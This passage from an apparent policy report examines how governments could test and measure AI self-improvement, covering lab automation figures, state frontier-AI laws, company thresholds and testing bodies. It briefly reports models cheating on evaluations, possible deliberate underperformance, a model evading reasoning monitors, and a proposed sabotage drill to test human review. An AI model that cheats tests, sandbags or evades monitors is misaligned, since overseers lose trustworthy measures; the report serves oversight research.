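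Testers should also report their budgets, scaffolds and scoring rules, and show the result under each reasonable rule, as METR did in June. Congress or a court could then see that GPT-5.6 Sol was above a 40-hour threshold under two rules and below it under the third. NIST would still have to choose one rule before testing began, because afterwards the developer would argue for whichever rule kept its model below the threshold.

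Having several teams test a model would help catch weak elicitation. If one team gets a much better result than the others and its transcripts show no cheating, officials should generally believe that result. But the teams could all miss the same ability if they used the same tasks or followed the same setup guide from the developer.

Evaluators also need to review the transcripts. METR uses AI systems and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Such review depends on the written reasoning being honest. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR says that an ordinary pre-release test cannot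 establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Finally, every score should come with an interval, and the law should specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold. But an interval covers only some of the uncertainty. When cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates. A rule about intervals also can't make the rest of the evidence public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could see the conclusions but not check much of the reasoning behind them.

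## Measuring how much AI research companies have already automated

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Few published estimates show as much about how far a company has automated its research, but this one doesn't show how much faster automation has made the research. To measure that, officials would need several kinds of company records and a way to check them.

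### Why test scores are not enough

A test can't show whether engineers trust a model with real work, or whether that work was slowing the research down. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside companies can. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, that evidence comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. The disclosure clause in H.R. 10180 would let officials ask for some of it.

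Chan and colleagues point out that most records measure automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend may appear when little time is left to respond. Tests can give earlier warning, because a company can delegate a job to a model only once the model can do it. Officials would learn most from having both records and tests.

A regulator could ask for at least five measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Public figures |
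|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | AI-written code as a share of all code the company adopts | Anthropic: over 80% (May 2026). Google: 75% |
| Share of research tasks led by AI | Tasks AI does mostly by itself, as a share of all research tasks | Anthropic: 26% (August 2026) |
| Work done without human review | AI outputs the company uses with no person checking them, as a share of all outputs | No direct figure |
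| Share of research computing directed by AI | Computing for experiments that AI chose and launched, as a share of all research computing | No direct figure |
| Research speed-up | Time the same progress would take without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI | Staff estimates only |

The easiest measure to collect is the share of code, which a company can count automatically. The most useful is the speed-up, but nobody can observe how long the same research would have taken without AI. Other records can help to fill the gap. Chan and colleagues list 14 measures, including computing's share of all research spending, which should rise as agents take over work that paid staff used to do. (It also rises when a company simply buys a bigger training run.)

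### What the companies report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI about an Anthropic essay, puts the share at less than 5% before the preview release of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's headline on the same essay put the current share at over 90%, so press reports of the essay disagree. Google put the AI-written share of its new code at 50% in early 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, and later at 75%. These shares count routine test code the same as the few lines that change how a model learns.

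Anthropic's 26% comes from its R&D Automation Index, which is meant to count research tasks instead of code. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "collaborates" level, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of Anthropic's research work had reached at least the "collaborates" level, and none was fully autonomous.

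Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model that overestimates or underestimates how much of a task it can handle might skew its ratings in the same direction.

Any index of this kind also depends on how it weights tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 tasks of one hour each and people lead 74 tasks of ten hours each. AI then leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks make up only about 3% of the total hours.

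OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met this goal by its own metrics. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

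OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours each uses 24 agent-hours, or three eight-hour workdays, even if three of the agents achieve nothing. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

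Spending figures can mislead in a similar way. The median OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but used more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August. Much of that rise came suddenly in late July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump reflects a new tool and perhaps a higher price per task, and the amount of research that agents did may have grown much less than spending did.

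The published figures on computing are even harder to interpret. In July OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. OpenAI did not give the starting point, so the share could have gone from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%. The figure would also leave out the experiments that those models launched, which may use far more computing than the models themselves.

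The best public evidence on unreviewed work is indirect. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. People may still review the finished code, but they rarely watch the agents produce it.

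### Why a high share can mean a small speed-up

Amdahl's law links these shares to the pace of research. With *a* for the share of all the work that AI does *k* times faster, the speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI does 80% of the coding ten times as fast. Then *a* is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the speed-up is 1 / (0.68 + 0.032), or about 1.4. A company could truthfully announce that AI writes 80% of its code while its research goes only 40% faster. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

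Human review reduces the gain further. In a project that used to take 100 hours, AI now does 32 hours of coding in 3.2 hours, so the project takes 71.2 hours. If engineers spend eight hours checking the AI's code, the total rises to 79.2 hours and the speed-up falls from about 1.4 to less than 1.3. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company could remove the bottleneck by reviewing less, so a rising speed-up might reflect weaker checks.

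Computing power sets another limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If agents propose ten times as many experiments and the company's chips can run only twice as many, most of the proposals have to wait. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, but it notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

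The formula can also understate the gain, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same work. When code takes less time to write, they can try ideas that were not worth a week of work before. AI also helps with tasks other than coding. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen as agents have got better at troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

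The speed-up also grows faster as AI's share of the work rises. With *k* at ten, raising that share from 30% to 40% lifts the speed-up from about 1.4 to 1.6, while raising it from 90% to 100% lifts the speed-up from about 5.3 to 10. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that depends on people could make progress much faster while barely changing the measures. A regulator who had seen shares climb for years with little effect on the pace could easily miss this acceleration.

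### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Even a large speed-up could be a one-time gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham, sets out when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power:

ε(Ȧ, *A*) + ε(Ȧ, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can reach the same capability with half as much computing power for training. Ȧ is the rate at which *A* improves, and *C* is the capability of the company's models. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. For example, ε(*C*, *A*) is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%.

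The term ε(Ȧ, *A*) represents the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below one because good ideas get harder to find. The product after it represents the feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable and those models find improvements faster.

The total has to exceed one because a company with better algorithms needs bigger improvements to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If the total is 0.9, doubling *A* makes improvements arrive 1.87 times as fast. Steady growth would require them to arrive twice as fast, so growth slows by about 7%. If the total is 1.1, improvements arrive 2.14 times as fast and growth speeds up by about 7%. A loop below the threshold still makes research faster than it would otherwise be, but the gains don't build on each other enough to keep it accelerating.

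To quantify the condition, the economists rewrite it as three factors whose product must exceed one. The first is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it is about 6.5. The third is how much each extra index point adds to research effort. It must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%, which is the paper's threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

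The paper's estimate of the actual value is 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had raised their output fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, compounded. If the true gain were twofold, it would be about 4% a point.

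Small changes to the assumptions could reverse the result. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If they do, and research effort still triples each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% average. Recent points may also have been worth more than that average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last six of the 16 points, each would have been worth about 26%. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort now grows faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

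In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation suggests that a self-sustaining loop is somewhat unlikely at present. It is much weaker evidence about next year because, according to the paper, each new point of capability should add more to research than the last.

An acceleration could also start and then stall. If a piece of training code already gets half of what a chip can deliver, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because AI's contributions so far have mostly been low-hanging fruit. If so, counting early successes would exaggerate the lasting effect. Models might also get much better at tasks with a clear score, such as optimising code, without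 getting much better at the work that most of the economy needs.

### The dispute over whether progress has sped up

Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, the threshold in its safety policy. Outsiders have reason to be careful with such findings. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept both criticisms after taking account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

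Ramez Naam, the commentator who thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models do at work, thinks OpenAI's data on real research tasks show flat success rates. But OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Its chart leaves out tasks with unclear outcomes, and an AI system judged the rest.

The success rate could also stay flat while agents improve, because researchers give agents harder jobs as they come to trust them. OpenAI reports that its staff now delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by how long a person would need removes only part of this effect, since two four-hour tasks can differ widely in difficulty. Naam's reading is a fair objection to claims of an explosion, but it doesn't show that agents have stopped improving.

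Dario Amodei, by contrast, argues that progress has sped up sharply. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September he published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader slowdown. His view can be reconciled with his company's finding, because faster progress need not come from automated research. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. A company with three times the chips should progress faster even if its models do none of the research.

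A chart of model capabilities therefore can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how much of each company's progress came from more people, more chips or AI doing the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and how fast each part is growing. Those figures would help much more than another count of merged code.

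### How to check the figures and how companies could distort them

A company could have reasons to distort the numbers in either direction. A high figure impresses investors and recruits, but a company would benefit from reporting a low one if high figures led to legal duties. Chan and colleagues expect that some companies might understate their automation to avoid government intervention.

| Measure | How a company could distort it | How an evaluator could check |
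|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Have AI produce long routine files to raise it, or have engineers paste in AI code under their own names to lower it | Match a sample of merged changes with the agents' logs |
| Share of research tasks led by AI | Split AI's work into many small tasks to raise it, or describe light supervision as "close direction" to lower it | Have independent raters score a random sample |
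| Work done without human review | Count a click as a review | Compare the size of each change with the time someone spent on it |
| Share of research computing directed by AI | Have a person press the button on runs that AI designed | Trace a sample of computing jobs back to whoever proposed them |
| Research speed-up | Choose convenient tasks or ask staff leading questions | Time similar work with and without AI, and have outsiders run the surveys |

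Evaluators could answer many of these questions at little expense by sampling a company's logs. If they rated a random sample of 400 research tasks from a company that claimed 26%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Two people should rate each task separately, without seeing the company's rating, so that officials can tell how often reasonable raters disagree about the word "leads". The sample has to come from complete records, because the margin of error doesn't account for bias in which projects a company chooses to include.

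Evaluators can also test the quality of review directly. Chan and colleagues suggest telling an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the company's working environment and counting how often the company's checks catch it. A company might report that people review 90% of its AI-written code, but that figure would mean much less if the reviewers missed most of the sabotage.

Computing records are probably the hardest to fake, because a company needs accurate ones to plan its training runs and control its costs. They show which jobs ran, for how long and on how many chips. But they may not show whose idea an experiment was, so evaluators would need to link each sampled job to the messages and documents behind it.

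Logs of AI output can understate AI's influence on the direction of research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into phases of research and found that high-level planning was a minimal share. But it measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and planning needs far fewer of them than coding. One sentence recommending that a team drop an experiment could redirect a month of work while barely changing the token count. Asking researchers how they made each major decision, as Chan and colleagues propose, would show more of this influence.

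*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If they answered 10% for researchers and 60% for computing power, a large supply of automated researchers would probably add little progress until the company had more chips. Because these answers are opinions, a timed experiment would give better evidence, but it would cost more, and companies may not want staff to work without AI for weeks.

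These measurements would be far more useful if companies shared common definitions. Anthropic's automation levels and OpenAI's list of research phases (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) already come from the same source, Epoch AI. A regulator could require every company to report the level of automation in each phase, weighted by the hours a person would need to do the work. Officials could then see whether AI had moved from building experiments to deciding which ones to run.

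Much of this information is commercially sensitive, especially how a company divides its computing. Chan and colleagues suggest that the confidential reports they want governments to collect could give totals for the whole industry. Publishing only totals could protect trade secrets, but totals would be a poor basis for oversight. If AI directed 60% of research computing at one company and 10% at each of four others of the same size, the industry figure would be 20%, and officials who saw only that figure would not know that one company was far ahead.

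## When a test would be required and what result would count as too high

A law requiring tests of self-improvement capability would have to specify which models it covers, when developers must test them, and what result counts as too high. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws that specify some of this. All three cover a developer's internal use of its own models, but they leave it to developers to decide which capabilities are dangerous and at what level. Only some companies have set such a level for AI research.

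### Which models a law would cover

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. Their heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by computing power too, then switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

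A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross the computing threshold, but the threshold may cover few models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI estimates that only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's AI Act already imposes its strictest duties. These outside estimates probably miss recent models whose developers disclose little.

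Better algorithms also make any fixed computing threshold less effective. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using a third of the computing next year and a ninth the year after. Most frontier companies would spend the savings on a bigger model, but a smaller model built mainly for AI research could stay under the threshold. Successful automated research would make such a model possible sooner.

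A revenue threshold would miss a company that sells nothing. Suppose a start-up spends $2 billion of its investors' money on chips and keeps its best model in-house as a research tool. Under the state laws, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The frontier rules in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would not cover the start-up at all, because they apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

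A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would base coverage on spending instead. According to CSIS, it covers a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous year. That would include the start-up. A spending threshold for self-improvement testing should count experiments as well as final training runs, because the final runs can be a small part of a company's research computing.

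Officials can also name models individually. The EU's AI Office can put a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the strictest category, and H.R. 10180 would let NIST's director decide which models count as frontier models. Designation can keep up with the technology better than a threshold set in a statute. But officials can't designate a model they have never heard of, and a company has no reason to announce one that it keeps for its own research.

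The best rule for this purpose would probably cover any company that spends more than a set amount on research computing each year, and let officials add others by name. It would apply to all the company's models, released or not. California could consider a similar rule when it reviews SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

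### Why a test before release can come too late

Suppose Northfield, the hypothetical company that signed an agreement under H.R. 10180, finishes training a model in January and its engineers start using it for AI research that week. In April they begin training its successor, using code and experiments that the first model produced. Government testers get the first model in June, a month before its public release, and find that it is excellent at AI research. By then it has done five months of this work, and its successor has been training for two. If officials delayed the release, customers would wait, but Northfield's research would continue.

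OpenAI has acknowledged that the risk starts before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it wrote that the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about its unreleased model Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards "across all stages of the training process". OpenAI was concerned about hacking, but a model's ability to do AI research also poses a risk before release.

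Testing during training would give the earliest warning but the least accurate result. An unfinished model lacks its final rounds of training and the tools that staff will later build for it, so it will usually score lower than the finished model would. Officials could run the engineering tasks on partly trained versions and save the open research questions for the finished model.

A test before internal deployment fits the risk best, but the law would have to define when internal deployment begins, because engineers use a model throughout its training and testing it also requires using it. A workable rule might require the test before more than 50 employees use the model for research, or before its agents take up more than 1% of the company's research computing. Those numbers are illustrations, but a company could measure either one from its own records. The rule would slow the company's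 research. The open research questions alone take about a week to run and several days to grade, so the company would lose weeks of work from its best model while its foreign rivals carried on.

Tests at fixed intervals avoid the problem of defining deployment, and they cover models that a company never releases. The Great American AI Act would have outside verifiers examine large developers within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The verifiers would audit compliance and risk management, but capability tests could follow the same schedule. A company might finish its next model the week after a test, so the draft would also let CAISI's director order extra audits after a substantial change to a model. A testing law could require both a test before wide internal use and repeat tests every few months while the company keeps improving the model or its tools.

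### What the state laws require for internal use

In all three state laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so it does not have to publish one for a model it keeps in-house. Separate provisions cover internal use, and their wording is nearly identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315.

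Each law requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

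| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule that the state agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule that the state agrees to |
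| Filing required to develop or operate a frontier model | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |

The start dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Oddly, the duty to send summaries in Illinois appears to begin a year before the duty to have a framework. Illinois is the only one of the three that requires a yearly outside audit.

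The filings in New York and Illinois list a company's owners, offices and contacts. Officials would learn from them who is building frontier models, even if none has been released, but not what the models can do.

None of the three laws includes AI research ability in its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, a model must help make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A model that triples the pace of Northfield's research does none of these things. Northfield could argue that faster research makes such an incident more likely, but it could also reasonably leave the subject out of its summaries. The federal draft would make that argument slightly easier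 because it drops the words "single incident".

The laws don't define "extensively" either. A developer could decide that use by 500 engineers is extensive and use by 400 is not, and then comply by following its own definition. The duty to provide summaries covers "any assessment" a developer has made, but prescribes no particular test. The summaries are also exempt from public records laws, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had looked at automated research at all.

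*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists potential recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to respond to. A short amendment to the law would address much of this challenge. It could require each framework to include a threshold for AI research ability and a test against that threshold before extensive internal use, and it could define "extensive" with a number.

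### The thresholds companies have set

Because the state laws let developers define their own thresholds, what counts as too high depends largely on the companies' policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of these policies in December 2025. Six covered automated AI research in some form: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Magic. Meta's policy covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. Both companies build frontier models, so a law that only enforced company thresholds would have had no self-improvement threshold to enforce against either.

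OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical, "irrespective of deployment plans". For self-improvement, a model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, roughly as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

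GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High level. METR judged in June 2026 that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached Critical. The two levels are so far apart that OpenAI's research could speed up from 1.5 to 4 times its 2024 pace without reaching Critical, unless the model also counted as a superhuman scientist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

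Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The company has found no such doubling, though METR questioned its evidence. By Amdahl's law, AI must speed up more than half of the work to double the pace, and more than four fifths to reach the fivefold gain in OpenAI's Critical threshold. If both companies measured pace in the same way, Anthropic would reach its threshold long before OpenAI reached Critical.

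Google DeepMind has set thresholds for machine-learning research, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels." In the 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches one level if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. It reaches another if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Officials could probably check the second level with a long enough trial, but for the first, the company decides how much acceleration is substantial.

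Companies can also change these thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that its rewritten framework left room to release one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. SB 53 requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it would not prevent such a change. A company close to its own threshold could therefore raise it.

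The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes a little further. As METR quotes it, companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company would therefore always have another tier to watch for, but it could set that tier very high, which is the main argument for having the government set the threshold.

OpenAI's handling of Astra offers one useful precedent on the standard of proof. In August 2026, while the model was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability, without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level. The same standard would suit tests of AI research, where the range of uncertainty around a score often includes the threshold.

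### Three ways to draw the line

A government could base its own line on a test score, a measured research speed-up or a minimum of human oversight.

A score, such as a 40-hour time horizon, is the only one of the three that is available before a model starts work. It would cause false alarms when a model did well on tidy tasks but added little to real research, perhaps because the company had no spare chips for the extra experiments. It would also miss models whose testers failed to bring out their full ability. And it describes only one copy of a model working on one task. Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at a time in August. A company running that many copies of a model with a 30-hour horizon might speed up its research more than one running a hundred copies of a model with a 50-hour horizon.

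The speed-up is the measure closest to what governments fear, but it gives a late warning. If Anthropic waited for six months of doubled pace before calling the doubling sustained, it would have made a year's worth of progress before the alarm. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, three months would bring 15 months' worth. Companies that sped up by buying more chips or hiring more people would set off false alarms. A threshold based on pace alone would also miss a company that needed more and more automation just to maintain its usual rate of progress.

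A minimum level of human oversight would limit how a company uses its models, regardless of what those models can do. The rule might require people to review at least 75% of code changes, or to approve every experiment above a certain size. Northfield reported that people reviewed 80% of its changes, which would meet the 75% requirement. But after officials found the ten-second approvals, the reviewed share fell to 62%, below the minimum. The rule would therefore miss careless review unless someone checked for it. It would also miss a company whose staff review everything properly while research goes three times as fast. Its false alarms would mostly be companies that let AI write routine test code without supervision, which is fairly harmless.

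With an oversight rule, nobody has to predict how capable a model will become. Companies can follow the rule now, and people stay involved as automation grows. But oversight slows research, and the pressure to relax the rule would grow as models improved.

Since each measure fails in a different way, it makes sense to use them in sequence. A high score would prompt officials to examine the company's records to see whether research had sped up and who was checking it. A false alarm would then mean only some paperwork and a few visits for the company. Oversight rules could apply all the time and become stricter if the speed-up was large. If a score alone could stop a project, a company's future might depend on a scoring rule like the one that moved GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to 71.

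### How much margin to leave

A model that is safely below a limit on the day of a test may be above it before the next one. Officials therefore need an alarm level, lower than the limit, at which they start to act. If capability grows at a steady rate:

alarm = *L* / 2^(*T*/*D*)

The alarm has to be set at *L* / 2^(*T*/*D*), where *L* is the limit, *T* is the time between tests and *D* is the time that capability takes to double. Suppose the limit is a 40-hour time horizon, horizons double every four months and tests are six months apart. Horizons then grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A model just under 14 hours at one test could be followed by one just under 40 hours at the next, so the alarm has to be at about 14 hours. If horizons double every 89 days, which is METR's faster estimate, they double just over twice between tests, and the alarm falls to about 10 hours.

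| Time between tests | Alarm if horizons double every four months | Alarm if horizons double every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34 hours | 32 hours |
| 3 months | 24 hours | 20 hours |
| 6 months | 14 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 months | 5 hours | 2 hours |

The choice of doubling time can determine whether a model sets off an alarm. With cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours, which is below the first six-month alarm but above the second. Its uncertainty range was 5 to 40 hours, so under a "cannot rule out" standard it would have set off both alarms and reached the limit.

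The lower alarm level does have a practical advantage. Until METR added longer tasks in November, it considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Its older tests could have shown roughly whether a model was above 10 or 14 hours, but not whether it was above 40.

By the same measure, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, so a government that adopted this rule today would find that the alarm level had already been reached. Officials could accept closer scrutiny as normal for the leading models, or they could choose a higher limit. If the limit were one working month, or 167 hours, the six-month alarm would be set at about 59 hours if horizons double every four months, or 40 hours if they double every 89 days.

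Real progress is also less smooth than the formula implies. The horizon more than doubled in a single release, from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. The time needed to run the tests and report the results also reduces the margin. If that takes a month, officials have to plan for seven months of growth, and the alarm threshold falls from 14 hours to 12.

The most serious weakness is the assumption that *D* stays the same. Successful automated research would shorten the doubling time, so the margin would be too small in the very case the tests are meant to detect. If horizons began to double every two months, capability would grow eightfold between six-monthly tests, and the alarm would have to be set at five hours. With monthly tests, it could be set at 28 hours.

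Frequent testing is therefore worth paying for, but only with part of the federal test set. At the prices estimated earlier, running the full set each month on one model from each of five companies would cost about $14 million a year, more than CAISI's regular budget. The computing for the engineering tasks, the part needed to estimate a time horizon, would cost about $3.8 million.

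## Who could run the tests and what access they would need

CAISI already tests frontier models, so it is the obvious office to test them for AI research ability. Congress could instead give the job to intelligence or energy agencies, to licensed private auditors, or to evaluators who work inside the companies. The choice matters more for this capability than for most, because the testers would need a company's best unreleased model, its research tools and some of its internal messages.

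### Four kinds of tester

The table gives a rough judgement of each arrangement.

| Tester | Expertise | Independence | Security clearance | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian office | Strong in AI testing, but few staff | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Some staff | $10 million a year for CAISI now; $84 million at the size IFP proposes | Days to weeks per model |
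| Intelligence or energy agencies | Strong in hacking and weapons, probably weaker in AI research | Good towards companies, but hard for outsiders to check | Most staff | Hard to see from outside | Weeks, plus time to share secret results |
| Licensed private auditors | Varies by firm | Weak if the company chooses and pays | Few staff | Companies usually pay | Yearly or half-yearly |
| Evaluators inside companies | Grows with time on site | Good at first, then at risk | Depends on who employs them | A few salaries per company | Almost immediate |

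CAISI is the best candidate to run the tests because it already has the agreements and the staff. Its weakness is its place in the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which might help with tests that need a lot of computing.

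Intelligence agencies protect secrets better than a standards office does. But keeping AI research scores secret would have little benefit, since they are of little use to criminals, and secrecy would stop outside researchers from checking the method. An intelligence agency might also want a strong research model for its own projects, and so have a reason to keep that model available.

A civilian office can recruit some of this expertise. According to Transformer, the interim director of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

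The idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies got its strongest support in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed it as a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. Krywko writes in Scientific American (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that evaluators at Anthropic would get about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings.

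Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

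Short postings would reduce the danger, but an evaluator needs time to learn how a company's systems work. A better safeguard might be for a government office to employ the evaluators and for colleagues who never visit the company to review their conclusions.

Redactions can also hide much of a report, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. An official with access to the full report could decide whether each redaction was justified.

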